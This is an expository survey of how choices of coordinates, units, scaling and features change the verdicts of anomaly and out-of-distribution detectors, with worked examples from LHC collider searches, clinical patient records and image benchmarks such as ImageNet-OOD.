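A reversible map can turn any distribution with positive density on a convex region into a uniform one. One such map applies the CDF of the first coordinate, then the CDF of the second coordinate given the first, and so on. Every point in the resulting unit cube has density 1, so low density can no longer distinguish any item from the rest. A variant of density scoring, which accepts items whose log-density is close to the average, fails too, because every item's log-density then equals the average.

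A map can also give each point any density someone wants. Let s(x) be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, x_D, and replace it with

z = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt.

The slope of z with respect to x_D is p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. For example, if items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, compressing the interval from 0.9 to 1 into 0.9 to 0.91 makes the items above 0.9 ten times as dense as the rest. Someone could use this change of coordinates to make every true outlier look normal without changing the trained model. It works even if the representation contains only relevant features, each on its own axis.

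Fixing the distribution in advance, as many networks do by learning a representation in which the data follow a standard bell curve, doesn't prevent this when there are two or more coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh proved that for any normal item and any outlier, some map exchanges the two and leaves the distribution of the data exactly as it was. The map first sends the data to the uniform cube, then stretches the cube linearly until a ball centered at the midpoint of the two items and containing both fits inside it. Next it rotates the ball's interior by half a turn at the distance of the two items from the center, with the angle shrinking to zero at the ball's surface. The rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform. Reversing the earlier steps restores the original distribution, with the two items exchanged.

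Nobody would use such a map by accident, but ordinary choices can have similar effects. In the image of black and white pixels from the opening section, the detector flags a dark grey, whose density is a tenth that of white, and misses the white pixels. The white pixels stand out to a viewer because they are far from the black ones, and the density at a point does not measure that distance.

Recording the square of each colour value instead changes the result. Squaring stretches the scale much more near 255 than near 10, so the white pixels become more than a thousand times less dense than the grey ones. Squaring is a reasonable choice, since ordinary image files store roughly the square root of the light's intensity. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point about cameras and film, which manufacturers tuned for particular purposes long before anyone ran a detector on the pictures.

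### Should a verdict survive re-description?

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, an anomaly detector should give the same verdicts after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. They argue by analogy with classification. A label such as "cat" belongs to the photographed animal, and an ideal classifier would find the right label from any lossless description. If being an outlier is also a fact about the object, an ideal detector should likewise identify outliers from any lossless description.

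Exchanging a normal item and an outlier shows that this principle is very restrictive. The exchange leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so a detector that uses only that distribution must mark the same region as normal before and after. But the two items have changed places, so they can keep their labels only if both had the same label to begin with. The same argument applies to any two items, so a detector that obeys the principle must label everything normal or everything novel.

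A classifier avoids this because each item keeps its label when the coordinates change. An anomaly detector also needs something besides the distribution, such as a reference distribution µ, as in the network example. If a user converts µ together with the data, the density relative to µ doesn't change, and neither do the verdicts. Defining novelty as low density in whatever coordinates the data arrived in is therefore incomplete. The definition is complete, and satisfies the principle, once someone states what the density is relative to.

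Physical meaning is a reasonable ground for preferring mass to a coordinate produced by a half-turn inside an abstract cube, but it doesn't help in choosing between a mass and its logarithm, which are both standard. Kasieczka and colleagues conclude that no set of coordinates is best in advance, because the best set depends on the kind of new event. They advise trying several.

### Ratios and what they require

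A likelihood ratio stays the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates divides both of its densities by the same factor:

(p_S/|f′|) / (p_B/|f′|) = p_S/p_B.

Ranking events by low density is the special case of likelihood-ratio ranking in which µ is uniform, and what counts as uniform depends on the coordinates. A µ uniform in mass assumes as many new jets between 100 and 200 GeV as between 200 and 300 GeV, while a µ uniform in the logarithm of mass assumes as many between 100 and 200 GeV as between 200 and 400 GeV. The two selections that agreed on 20% of events were therefore likelihood-ratio selections for two different guesses about new physics. Using a ratio makes the guess explicit but, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, someone still has to choose µ.

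The classifier in the physicists' tests avoids most of this guess by taking the new events from the data. If a share λ of the target sample is new, the ratio of the target's density to the reference's is

λ·(p_S/p_B) + (1 − λ).

This increases with p_S/p_B, so the two rank events identically, and nobody needs to know p_S or λ. Physicists call the method *weak supervision* because the classifier learns from two mixed samples instead of labelled events.

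Weak supervision needs a reference that closely matches the ordinary events in the target. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery* warns that the classifier will otherwise mostly learn the mismatch, because new events are so rare. *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2026) likewise states that the classifier's score matches the optimal one only if the training is perfect and the reference is ideal. If the target contains no new events, the classifier fits random differences between the samples. The 10% share of new events in the artificial test was generous. Weak supervision also looks for groups of events, so it cannot judge a single strange one.

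### Collider searches since 2025

The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, applied the method to collisions recorded from 2015 to 2018. It assumed that a new particle would produce pairs of jets whose combined mass lies in a narrow window, so data from outside the window could supply the reference. It built the reference in two ways, by reweighting simulated events and by transforming real events from either side of the window. It repeated the search for seven windows and found no significant excess.

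The ratio is invariant between descriptions that carry the same information, but the ATLAS physicists still had to choose which information to include. They used three sets of features, each carrying different information: the jet masses alone, the masses with τ₂/τ₁, and both of these with a similar quotient for three prongs. They compare this choice to choosing where to look in a traditional search. Adding a feature lets the classifier notice more kinds of particle but makes it harder to train, so it may become less sensitive to some of them.

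Coordinates also affect how well a network can learn the ratio from limited data. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables*, Brennan, Vami and colleagues (2025) tested a search for new particles that decay to pairs of tau leptons (heavy relatives of the electron). They described each simulated event with two groups of coordinates, one on a simplex and one on a sphere. They kept only the simplex group because the normalizing flow that generated their reference sample had trouble with the sphere's shape, though a perfect classifier might have used the discarded coordinates.

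Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, explain why this dependence grows as anomalies become scarcer. A flexible model can learn what anomalies look like if the data contain many of them, but with fewer examples it relies more on its built-in assumptions. Their detector learns the ratio with a handful of Gaussian kernels, each covering a small region. Which events share a region depends on distances in the chosen feature space, so the choice of space still influences the estimate.

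Low-density methods remain in use, partly because some decisions have to be made one event at a time. Bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second at the LHC, and the ATLAS trigger system selects about 1,250 events a second to save. It must select them before a large target sample is available. *A-GHOST* (2026) describes an autoencoder for this setting. Its inputs are the logarithm of each jet's momentum (less 10 GeV) and the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the jet's rescaled angles. Both functions bring the input distributions closer to bell curves. The inverse hyperbolic tangent also stretches the ends of the angular range, which lowers the density there.

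*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) goes further and adjusts eight jet features so that each follows a bell curve. This is the CDF map from the artificial test with one more step, and it can hide gaps in the data. If half of the ordinary jets have low values of some feature and half have high values, with almost none between, the adjustment moves a jet from the gap to the centre of the bell curve, where that feature's density is highest. The detector can then flag the jet only for an unusual combination with other features.

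Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, rank real collisions by low density over 61 standardized features. Their selection was stable when they changed the random starting point of the training and the threshold. These checks are useful, but neither changes the coordinates, and standardizing changes them only linearly. They found that the selected events differed from the rest mainly in the internal structure of the jets, and they claim no new physics.

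Another response is to look for coordinates with a physical justification. Whitten, Cicero and Hong (2026), in *Equiprobability Anomaly Detector Using Angular Distributions*, score simulated events by their density in ten variables that describe the decay of a pair of top quarks. Eight are angles within the two decays, one is the direction in which a top quark emerges, and one measures the pair's motion along the beam. Rotating the laboratory doesn't change the size of a patch of directions, and observers moving at different speeds along the beam measure the same intervals of the last variable. These symmetries fix a natural measure of volume.

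This method works very well when new events follow the natural measure. In the paper's simplest example, ordinary events come from a particle that decays more often in some directions, and new events from one that decays equally in all directions. Low density then gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio, which no detector can beat. But symmetry doesn't guarantee that new particles behave this way. For pairs of hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons, the method reached an AUROC of 0.67, about the same as a normalizing flow (0.66) and better than an autoencoder (0.57). Classifiers trained on examples of the new events reached about 0.92.

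These results assume that the physicist knows which particle produced which jet. A real particle detector records only the jets, so Whitten and colleagues assigned them to particles by choosing the arrangement that best matched the known masses of the top quark and the W boson, one of its decay products. The AUROC then fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The assignment treats every event as a pair of top quarks, so it makes the new events look like top quarks before the anomaly detector computes any density.

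## Patient records: units, weights and the number of features

Converting every mass from GeV to TeV does not change how an exact density ranks collisions, but detectors for medical records rarely have an exact density. They usually estimate how crowded the space around a patient is from the distances to other patients. Those distances combine quantities in different units, such as years and milligrams per decilitre, so changing one unit can change which patient looks more unusual.

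### Two scores based on distance

The simplest score is the distance from a new patient to their *k-th nearest neighbour* among the known patients. If k is larger than 1, a single odd record nearby is not enough to make the new patient look normal. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) compared 32 detectors on 52 tabular datasets, and this score did best overall.

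It applies the same yardstick everywhere, though, and some groups of patients are more tightly packed than others. The *local outlier factor* (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares each patient with the immediate neighbourhood:

1. For each known record, find the distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For the new record, take its k nearest neighbours. Count each as lying at its actual distance or at the distance from step 1, whichever is larger. This steadies the result when records lie very close together.
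3. Average these k distances and take the reciprocal, which gives the new record's local density.
4. Compute the neighbours' local densities in the same way, average them, and divide by the new record's local density.

A result near 1 means the new record is about as crowded as its neighbours. Suppose a clinic has three fasting glucose readings of 80, 81 and 82 mg/dL and three after meals of 120, 130 and 140. Two new readings are 87 and 150, and k is 2.

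| New reading | Distance to second neighbour | Local density | Neighbours' average density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| 150 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.058 | 1.2 |

By neighbour distance, 150 is the more novel reading, but by LOF it is 87. A reading of 87 is a healthy fasting value, and it stands out only because the three fasting readings happen to be so close together that it lies well outside their group.

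If the clinic converts all eight readings to mmol/L by dividing by 18, the neighbour distances shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same. LOF does not change, because it is a ratio. With a single feature, then, a change of unit does not affect the novelty ranking.

### Years against milligrams

Suppose a normal patient is 50 years old and has a glucose of 90 mg/dL. Patient A is also 50 but has a glucose of 126 mg/dL. Patient B has a glucose of 90 mg/dL but is 60 years old.

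| | Difference from the normal patient | Distance with glucose in mg/dL | Distance with glucose in mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 36 mg/dL (2 mmol/L) | 36 | 2 |
| Patient B | 10 years | 10 | 10 |

Patient A is more novel in one unit and patient B in the other. A doctor would look at A first, because 126 mg/dL in a fasting sample is a standard threshold for diagnosing diabetes, but the detector's input doesn't include that threshold.

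Adding differences in age and glucose requires an exchange rate between them. The unit used for glucose sets that rate, although neither unit was chosen for this comparison. One year counts as much as 1 mg/dL if glucose is recorded in mg/dL, and as much as 18 mg/dL if it is recorded in mmol/L. Patient A is farther away if one year counts as less than 3.6 mg/dL, so A is farther away when glucose is in mg/dL but not when it is in mmol/L.

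The rate matters less as records accumulate, because the k-th neighbour of a typical patient gets closer and the ranking approaches a ranking by density, which changing units does not affect. With many features, however, getting near that density ranking would take far more patients than a hospital has.

### Letting the data set the exchange rate

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by some measure of its spread. Many recipes also subtract an average, but that doesn't affect distances. Different measures of spread give the features different weights.

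*Standardizing* divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation in a comparison group, so the distance no longer depends on the units but does depend on the group chosen. If the clinic's normal patients have a standard deviation of 15 years in age and 10 mg/dL in glucose, A is 3.6 units away and B only 0.67. If the clinic instead screens people around the age of 50, with a standard deviation of 2 years, B is 5 units away and becomes the more novel patient.

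*Min-max scaling* divides by the range. With ages from 20 to 80 and glucose from 65 to 125, both ranges are 60, so A's distance is 0.6 and B's is 0.17. If someone types one glucose reading of 90 as 900, the glucose range becomes 835 and A's distance falls to 0.04, which reverses the order. Dividing by the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the values, avoids this because one extreme value barely changes it. Bouman and colleagues scaled all 52 tables this way for that reason.

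Another option replaces each value by its *rank* among the known values. Ranks stay the same under any increasing change of scale, such as taking logarithms, and a decreasing one reverses them. This is the CDF map from the collider search, applied to one feature at a time. If every known reading is below 126, then 126 and 400 get the same rank.

The *Mahalanobis distance* also takes account of how features vary together. For two standardized differences a and b with correlation r, its square is

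(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

If age and glucose have a correlation of 0.6, a patient one standard deviation above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.12 from the centre, while a patient one standard deviation above average in age and one below in glucose has a distance of 2.24. Without the correlation, both distances would be 1.41. The distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of features, such as recording the sum and difference of two features, provided the user recomputes the spreads and correlations. Taking logarithms changes it.

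### Kernels and their width

A Gaussian kernel gives features the same relative weights as the distance it uses. With a width s of 10, B's similarity to the normal patient is 0.61 whether glucose is in mg/dL or mmol/L, but A's is 0.002 in mg/dL and 0.98 in mmol/L.

The width, which sets how far "near" reaches, can also change the order of two items when the metric is fixed. Return to the six glucose readings and compare a new reading of 100, in the gap between the groups, with one of 150, beyond them all. Averaging each one's similarity to the six known readings gives the following:

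| Width | Reading of 100 | Reading of 150 | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/dL | 0.11 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 50 mg/dL | 0.88 | 0.65 | 150 |

The narrow kernel keeps the two groups separate, so values in the gap between them are unusual. The wide kernel merges them into one group with 100 near its middle.

Ruff and colleagues changed what a detector responded to by changing its kernel's metric. The detector's task was to find stains and small holes in photographs of wood. With a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, it had the best AUROC of nine methods, 0.95, but they traced its scores back to the pixels and found that it was reacting to the grain of the wood. They replaced the kernel with one that blurs the image horizontally before measuring distance, which weakens the vertical grain. The scores then depended somewhat more on the real defects, and the AUROC fell to 0.87. They consider 0.87 the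 more realistic estimate of performance on new wood, because the grain and the defects happened to be correlated in the test images.

### How much scaling matters in practice

Ruff and colleagues also searched for thyroid disease in 3,772 patient records with six measurements each, 93 of them anomalies. They trained a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel and tried 11 widths. Without scaling, the best AUROC on the validation data was 0.84. Scaling each feature by its median and interquartile range raised it to 0.99, and on separate test data the detector found every anomaly at a false alarm rate of 14.8%. The validation set had only nine anomalies, and the best unscaled detector used the narrowest width tried, so even narrower widths might have reduced the gap. They used the labelled anomalies to pick the width, which a clinic with no diagnosed cases couldn't do.

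Dividing by a spread corrects only for linear changes of unit. Some quantities have two standard scales that are related nonlinearly, such as fuel efficiency in kilometres per litre and litres per 100 km. Agrahari Baniya, Aryal and KC (2021), in *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique*, applied four nonlinear changes to every feature in eight datasets, then min-max scaled the results. The datasets included Annthyroid, with 7,200 thyroid records, 534 of them anomalies, and Pima, with 768 diabetes records. They tested LOF and the *isolation forest*, which cuts the data at random places and treats a record as novel if few cuts separate it from the rest.

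| Scale of every feature | Annthyroid, LOF | Annthyroid, forest | Pima, LOF | Pima, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Square | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Square root | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Logarithm | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Inverse | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Ranks | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The figures are AUROCs. Taking logarithms helps on the thyroid records but makes both detectors worse than guessing on the diabetes records. Inverting every measurement, as in the lowest row of scales, is an extreme case that no clinic would use, but square roots and logarithms are ordinary choices. Replacing values with their ranks gives the same result whatever the original scale, but on Annthyroid with LOF that result is well below the best. Agrahari Baniya and colleagues propose a compromise that ranks each value among seven randomly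 drawn ones, repeats this ten times and averages the ranks. This keeps some of the original spacing, and its results were the most consistent across the eight datasets. They recommend it mainly when nobody knows how the data were measured.

Normalizing can also remove the anomaly. In *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Hamon, Lemaire and colleagues (2025) cut heart recordings, server statistics and other series into short windows and compared three ways of normalizing each window with leaving it unchanged. The unchanged windows had the best average rank in 11 of 16 settings and tied for best in another. A likely reason is that normalizing a window discards its height and level, so a heartbeat twice as tall as the others looks ordinary.

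This is consistent with the thyroid result, because the two experiments scaled different things. Ruff and colleagues divided each feature by its spread across patients, while Hamon and colleagues divided each window by its own spread. When Hamon and colleagues also scaled each computed feature across all windows, LOF improved on most of their datasets but got worse on the heart recordings.

They also replaced the raw windows with up to 777 computed features, such as averages and measures of periodicity. The isolation forest did better with the features in all 16 comparisons, while LOF did better with them in only four. Hamon and colleagues suggest that the large number of features caused problems for LOF's distances. The diabetes results show that changes of scale can affect the isolation forest, although Hamon and colleagues describe it as relying on the order of values, which would make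 it immune to such changes. The forest places its cuts at random between the lowest and highest values, so stretching part of a scale makes cuts there more likely.

### Why extra features can hide an anomaly

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, studied how the number of features affects detection in the Pima records. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients only and tested whether it could pick out those with diabetes, starting with the most relevant feature and adding the others one by one. Detection improved up to four features, then got worse with each addition up to all eight. They conclude that four features are needed to separate the groups and that the other four only add noise. This is one small dataset, and ranking the features by relevance requires some knowledge of how they relate to diabetes.

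Their theorem explains the decline in an idealized case. Each normal patient has d independent features that follow the standard bell curve. Anomalous patients are the same except that one feature is shifted by Δ standard deviations. The detector uses the exact distribution of normal patients and flags patients where its density is low, which here means a large squared distance from the centre, S = x₁² + … + x_d².

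For normal patients, S has mean d and variance 2d, because each squared feature contributes 1 to the mean and 2 to the variance. For anomalous patients, the mean is d + Δ² and the variance 2d + 4Δ². The anomaly therefore adds Δ² to S on average, however many features there are, while the ordinary variation of S grows like √(2d). If the threshold is y standard deviations above the normal mean, then for large d

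detection rate ≈ false alarm rate + Δ² · e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd).

The second term shrinks as 1/√d, so the detector ends up no better than one that flags patients at random. For a shift of 3 standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 5%, the exact distributions give these detection rates:

| Features | Average addition to S from the anomaly | Ordinary variation of S (standard deviation) | Anomalies detected |
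|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.4 | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 9 | 14 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 141 | 6% |

Reiss and colleagues give the anomalous mean as 2d + Δ² in their proof sketch but use d + Δ² in the integral that follows. The integral is right, because with a mean of 2d + Δ² the gap between the groups would grow faster than the variation as d increases, and detection would become perfect, the opposite of what the theorem states.

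The records with 10,000 features contain all the information about the anomaly. A detector that gave all its weight to the shifted feature would still catch 85% of the anomalies. Detection gets worse because the 9,999 irrelevant features get the same weight as the shifted one.

The theorem also depends on the shift staying in one feature. If a disease moves every feature by half a standard deviation, a detector using one feature catches 8% of patients at the same false alarm rate, while a detector using 100 features catches about half. Extra features help when anomalies affect many of them. Real features also tend to be correlated, so 10,000 of them may vary in far fewer than 10,000 independent ways. Reiss and colleagues expect their principle to hold for more complicated distributions but leave that to future work.

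### The same problem in images

They then tested image detectors on Cars3D (17,568 images of car models from different viewpoints), RaFD (8,040 photographs of faces) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). In each test they chose a property, such as facial expression, treated one of its values as normal and the others as anomalous, and scored new images by the distance to their ten nearest neighbours in a neural network's features. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies included. The table gives the AUROCs for DINO, a network that learned its features from unlabelled photographs.

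| Images | Property that defines the anomaly | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Height of the camera | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Cars3D | Direction of view | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Cars3D | Car model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RaFD | Angle of the head | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RaFD | Identity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RaFD | Expression | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 0.59 | 0.87 |
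| CelebA | Hair style | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | Beard style | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The features contain information about beards, since a linear classifier can extract it, but distances in the same features hardly reflect it. Reiss and colleagues found much the same pattern in the four other networks they tested, and they attribute the gap between classifier and distances to features that describe too much. That fits their theorem, though part of the gap comes from the classifier's advantage of having labelled examples. Unequal weights probably contribute too, since a different face may move an image much farther in feature space than a different expression on the same face.

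In a harder version of the test, one value was anomalous and all the others were normal. Here they also tried guidance, retraining a network to distinguish the normal values of a property that someone had chosen. The nearest-neighbour AUROCs, averaged over three properties per dataset, were:

| Images | Best without guidance | Guided by the right property | Guided by a wrong property |
|---|---|---|---|
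| Cars3D | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| RaFD | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the cars and the RaFD faces, wrong guidance performed worse than no guidance. When the anomaly was an unfamiliar person, guidance by identity scored 0.999 and guidance by head angle scored 0.73.

### Can weights be learned without examples of anomalies?

In the theorem's setting, no method can learn the feature weights from normal records. All the features have the same distribution among normal patients, so those records can't be used to tell which feature a disease will shift. Any automatic weighting method has to assume that features which are informative in some other way will also reveal the anomalies.

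Recent results for such methods are discouraging even on easier tasks. In *Worse than Random*, Rajabinasab, Chelly and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods that select features without labels with random selection, on 23 datasets with hundreds or thousands of features. None was significantly better than the average of 100 random picks. The tasks were classification and clustering, where many features carry overlapping information and a random handful is often good enough. Rajabinasab and colleagues point out that random picks should do badly when only a few features matter, as in the theorem. A good selection method could help more there, but these experiments do not test whether any of the eight would.

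In *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, report a more successful method. It treats each feature as a point, uses the distances to the most similar features, and favours features whose neighbourhoods have a simple structure. On the same kinds of task, it ranked first in three of four classifier evaluations and second in the other. They did not test it on anomaly detection either.

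*Refining Filter Global Feature Weighting for Fully-Unsupervised Clustering* (2025) describes a way to weight features by how much they help to tell provisional clusters apart. Its results depend on how good those clusters are. Finding clusters usually requires a distance, so an initial weighting already affects the results.

Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, recommends choosing features from knowledge of the task. To monitor security cameras, he and Reiss recorded the speed of objects, the poses of people and the type of object, because they expected anomalies in these features. Standard distance and density scores then gave the best results on three widely used datasets. This approach works less well in scientific discovery, where nobody knows which property the next surprise will involve. Hoshen poses a smaller version of that problem as a challenge, which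 is to find the most anomalous image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects.

Weights can also come from anomalies that turn up later. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, describes a plan to score new transmissions from tests at the end of the production line and adjust the weights of the test phases as warranty claims arrive. A transmission with no claim after a year might count as normal. Such feedback takes time to become useful. In the simulations of *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), detectors that ignored labels did best until about 20 to 50 labelled anomalies were available.

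## Photographs: new kinds of object versus changed conditions

The columns of a patient record have names, so a clinic can discuss how much each one should count. Most image detectors instead use a neural network to turn a photograph's pixels into unnamed features. The network usually learned these features while being trained for another task, such as sorting photographs by the object they show.

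Suppose a model was trained on photographs of beagles and poodles on grass, and of ships at sea. A new photograph shows a beagle in snow. The breed is familiar but the snowy background is new, so the photograph is novel only if the judgment takes the background into account.

### One photograph, three lists of labels

Researchers who study image classifiers call this problem *out-of-distribution detection* and distinguish two ways new photographs can differ from the training photographs. Let x be a photograph and y its label.

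- *Covariate shift* changes the photographs but not what they should be called. The distribution p(x) is different, while p(y|x), the probability that a given photograph has a given label, stays the same. Night-time images from a camera that supplied only daytime training images are an example.
- *Semantic novelty* is novelty of kind. The new photographs show classes that had no examples in training.

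A *nuisance variable* is a property whose unusual values the user does not want to count as novelty. For someone who wants to recognise dog breeds, the background is a nuisance variable.

Both definitions contain the label y, so neither can be applied without a list of labels. The table compares the photograph of the beagle in snow with one of a wolf on grass.

| Labels | Beagle in snow | Wolf on grass |
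|---|---|---|
| beagle, poodle, ship | covariate shift | new class |
| animal, ship | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| grass, sea | new class | covariate shift |

Each list sorts the training photographs perfectly, so we can't tell from them which list is right. Someone who wanted to map snow cover from holiday snapshots would use a list of scenes and treat the dogs as irrelevant.

The classes a network learns may also differ from the ones people labeled. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It might have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat would then be a new class by its label but an ordinary animal by the network's boundary.

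### Benchmarks with new classes and unchanged conditions

To test whether a detector notices new classes, researchers need photographs in which only the class is new. In an early attempt, *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) left out one type of car at a time, such as the ambulance or the jeep, and tested whether a classifier trained on the other types would be less confident about the missing one. Because the label was the type of car, paint, camera angle and background counted as nuisance variation. Also training the network to predict some parts of an image from others raised its accuracy on the known types in all ten cases and improved detection by confidence in nine.

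Yang and colleagues did this on a larger scale. The known classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They looked for new classes in ImageNet-21K, a larger collection gathered in the same way, and removed every class whose status was doubtful:

1. They dropped any class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Frozen dessert" had to go because ice cream was already known.
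2. They dropped all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. It does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle", for example.
3. They widened each known class to the broadest category that a classifier might have learned instead, as with the dogs that might stand for animals.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing, by eye, classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and six more removing mislabelled images. A viola looks too much like a violin, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver.

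The result, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Its list of labels therefore comes from WordNet's editors, ImageNet's makers and the judgment of three researchers. The second step also leaves the benchmark with no new animals, so it can't show whether a detector would notice the wolf.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The simplest scores an image by the classifier's *confidence*, the highest probability it gives to any label, and treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. The table gives average AUROCs for this detector, for ViM, which combines a network's features with its outputs, and for two detectors that use only distances between features.

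| Detector | New classes from a different collection (OpenImage-O) | New classes in ImageNet-OOD | New classes in ImageNet-OOD, with sketches of known classes as the normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

ViM's advantage over confidence disappeared when the new classes came from the same kind of collection as the known ones. Some of its earlier success may have come from detecting the change of collection. In the last column, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked a photograph of a new kind of object above a sketch of a known one only about a quarter of the time, so it usually scored the sketch as more novel.

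Much smaller changes also affect novelty rankings. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a class the classifier knew. The classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ViM ranked as more novel than the ostrich fell from over 99% to 62%. They also ran detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. These detectors tended to flag blurred images as novel and accept noisy ones, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD was near chance. Some of the detectors' response to changed conditions is therefore present before any training.

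OpenOOD, a widely used suite of benchmarks, includes several degrees of difference. According to *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025), OpenOOD's "near" sets differ from the known images only in their classes, while its "far" sets also differ in appearance and are easier to detect. For ImageNet, the far sets include close-ups of textures and photographs of wild species. A "full-spectrum" version adds corrupted images, other artistic styles and harder photographs of known classes, and counts them all as normal. This makes corruption and style nuisance features, so a detector scores lower if it flags images as novel because of either.

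Humblot-Renaux and colleagues average the predictions of three classifiers, two of which use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. They report that the combination beats earlier methods and is more robust to changed conditions. CLIP adds knowledge from outside the training set, but that knowledge is incomplete. On photographs of textures, CLIP without further training was much worse than a small network trained on textures at spotting new classes similar to the known ones.

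### What the features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, investigated why detectors do so poorly on sets like ImageNet-OOD. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, two convolutional (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, the texture set and the set of wild species.

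To measure how well the features can separate known from novel images, they trained a linear classifier on both kinds and tested it on held-out images. Real detectors have no examples of the novelty they will encounter, so they treat this classifier's AUROC as the upper limit for any method using the same features. On the hard sets, it was well below 1. The limit is approximate because a curved boundary might separate the images better.

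They then measured the gap between this limit and the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the main directions of variation in the combined known and novel features, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best AUROC. Keeping only the most relevant directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and closed nearly the whole gap for the two transformers. One would expect this from the no-free-lunch theorem on irrelevant features.

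However, choosing which directions to use requires the novel images. When Li and colleagues used the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD on the ViT-S/16 features, detection of textures and wild species got worse. As with the normal patient records, we can't tell from the known photographs which weights will help.

Li and colleagues also tested the weights in the Mahalanobis distance, which here come from fitting a bell curve to each known class. As they gradually replaced these with equal weights for every direction, the model described the known images less and less well, but detection improved at every step.

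Sometimes reweighting the features cannot help detect a new kind of object, because the features don't separate it from a known one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then tried to detect dogs as a new class. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The network could learn to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs.

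### Why Li and colleagues think the question is misdirected

A feature distance measures how unusual an image's features are, and low confidence means the classifier does not strongly favor any one known label. Li and colleagues argue that the user instead wants to know whether the image came from a different distribution than the training set. They distinguish this from whether the image is an outlier, since a rare photograph may still come from the training distribution.

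A classifier's uncertainty does not always match how novel a photograph is. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about the label, but these photographs are as familiar as any in the collection. Detectors that rely on the classifier's outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifier was as confident about close-ups of striped textures as about known objects, and detection was near chance.

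By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is out-of-distribution rises with p(x|OOD)/p(x), the likelihood ratio used in the collider searches. Li and colleagues want methods that at least try to estimate this probability, but someone still has to choose p(x|OOD), as with µ.

Their experiment with an "anything else" class shows how much that choice matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

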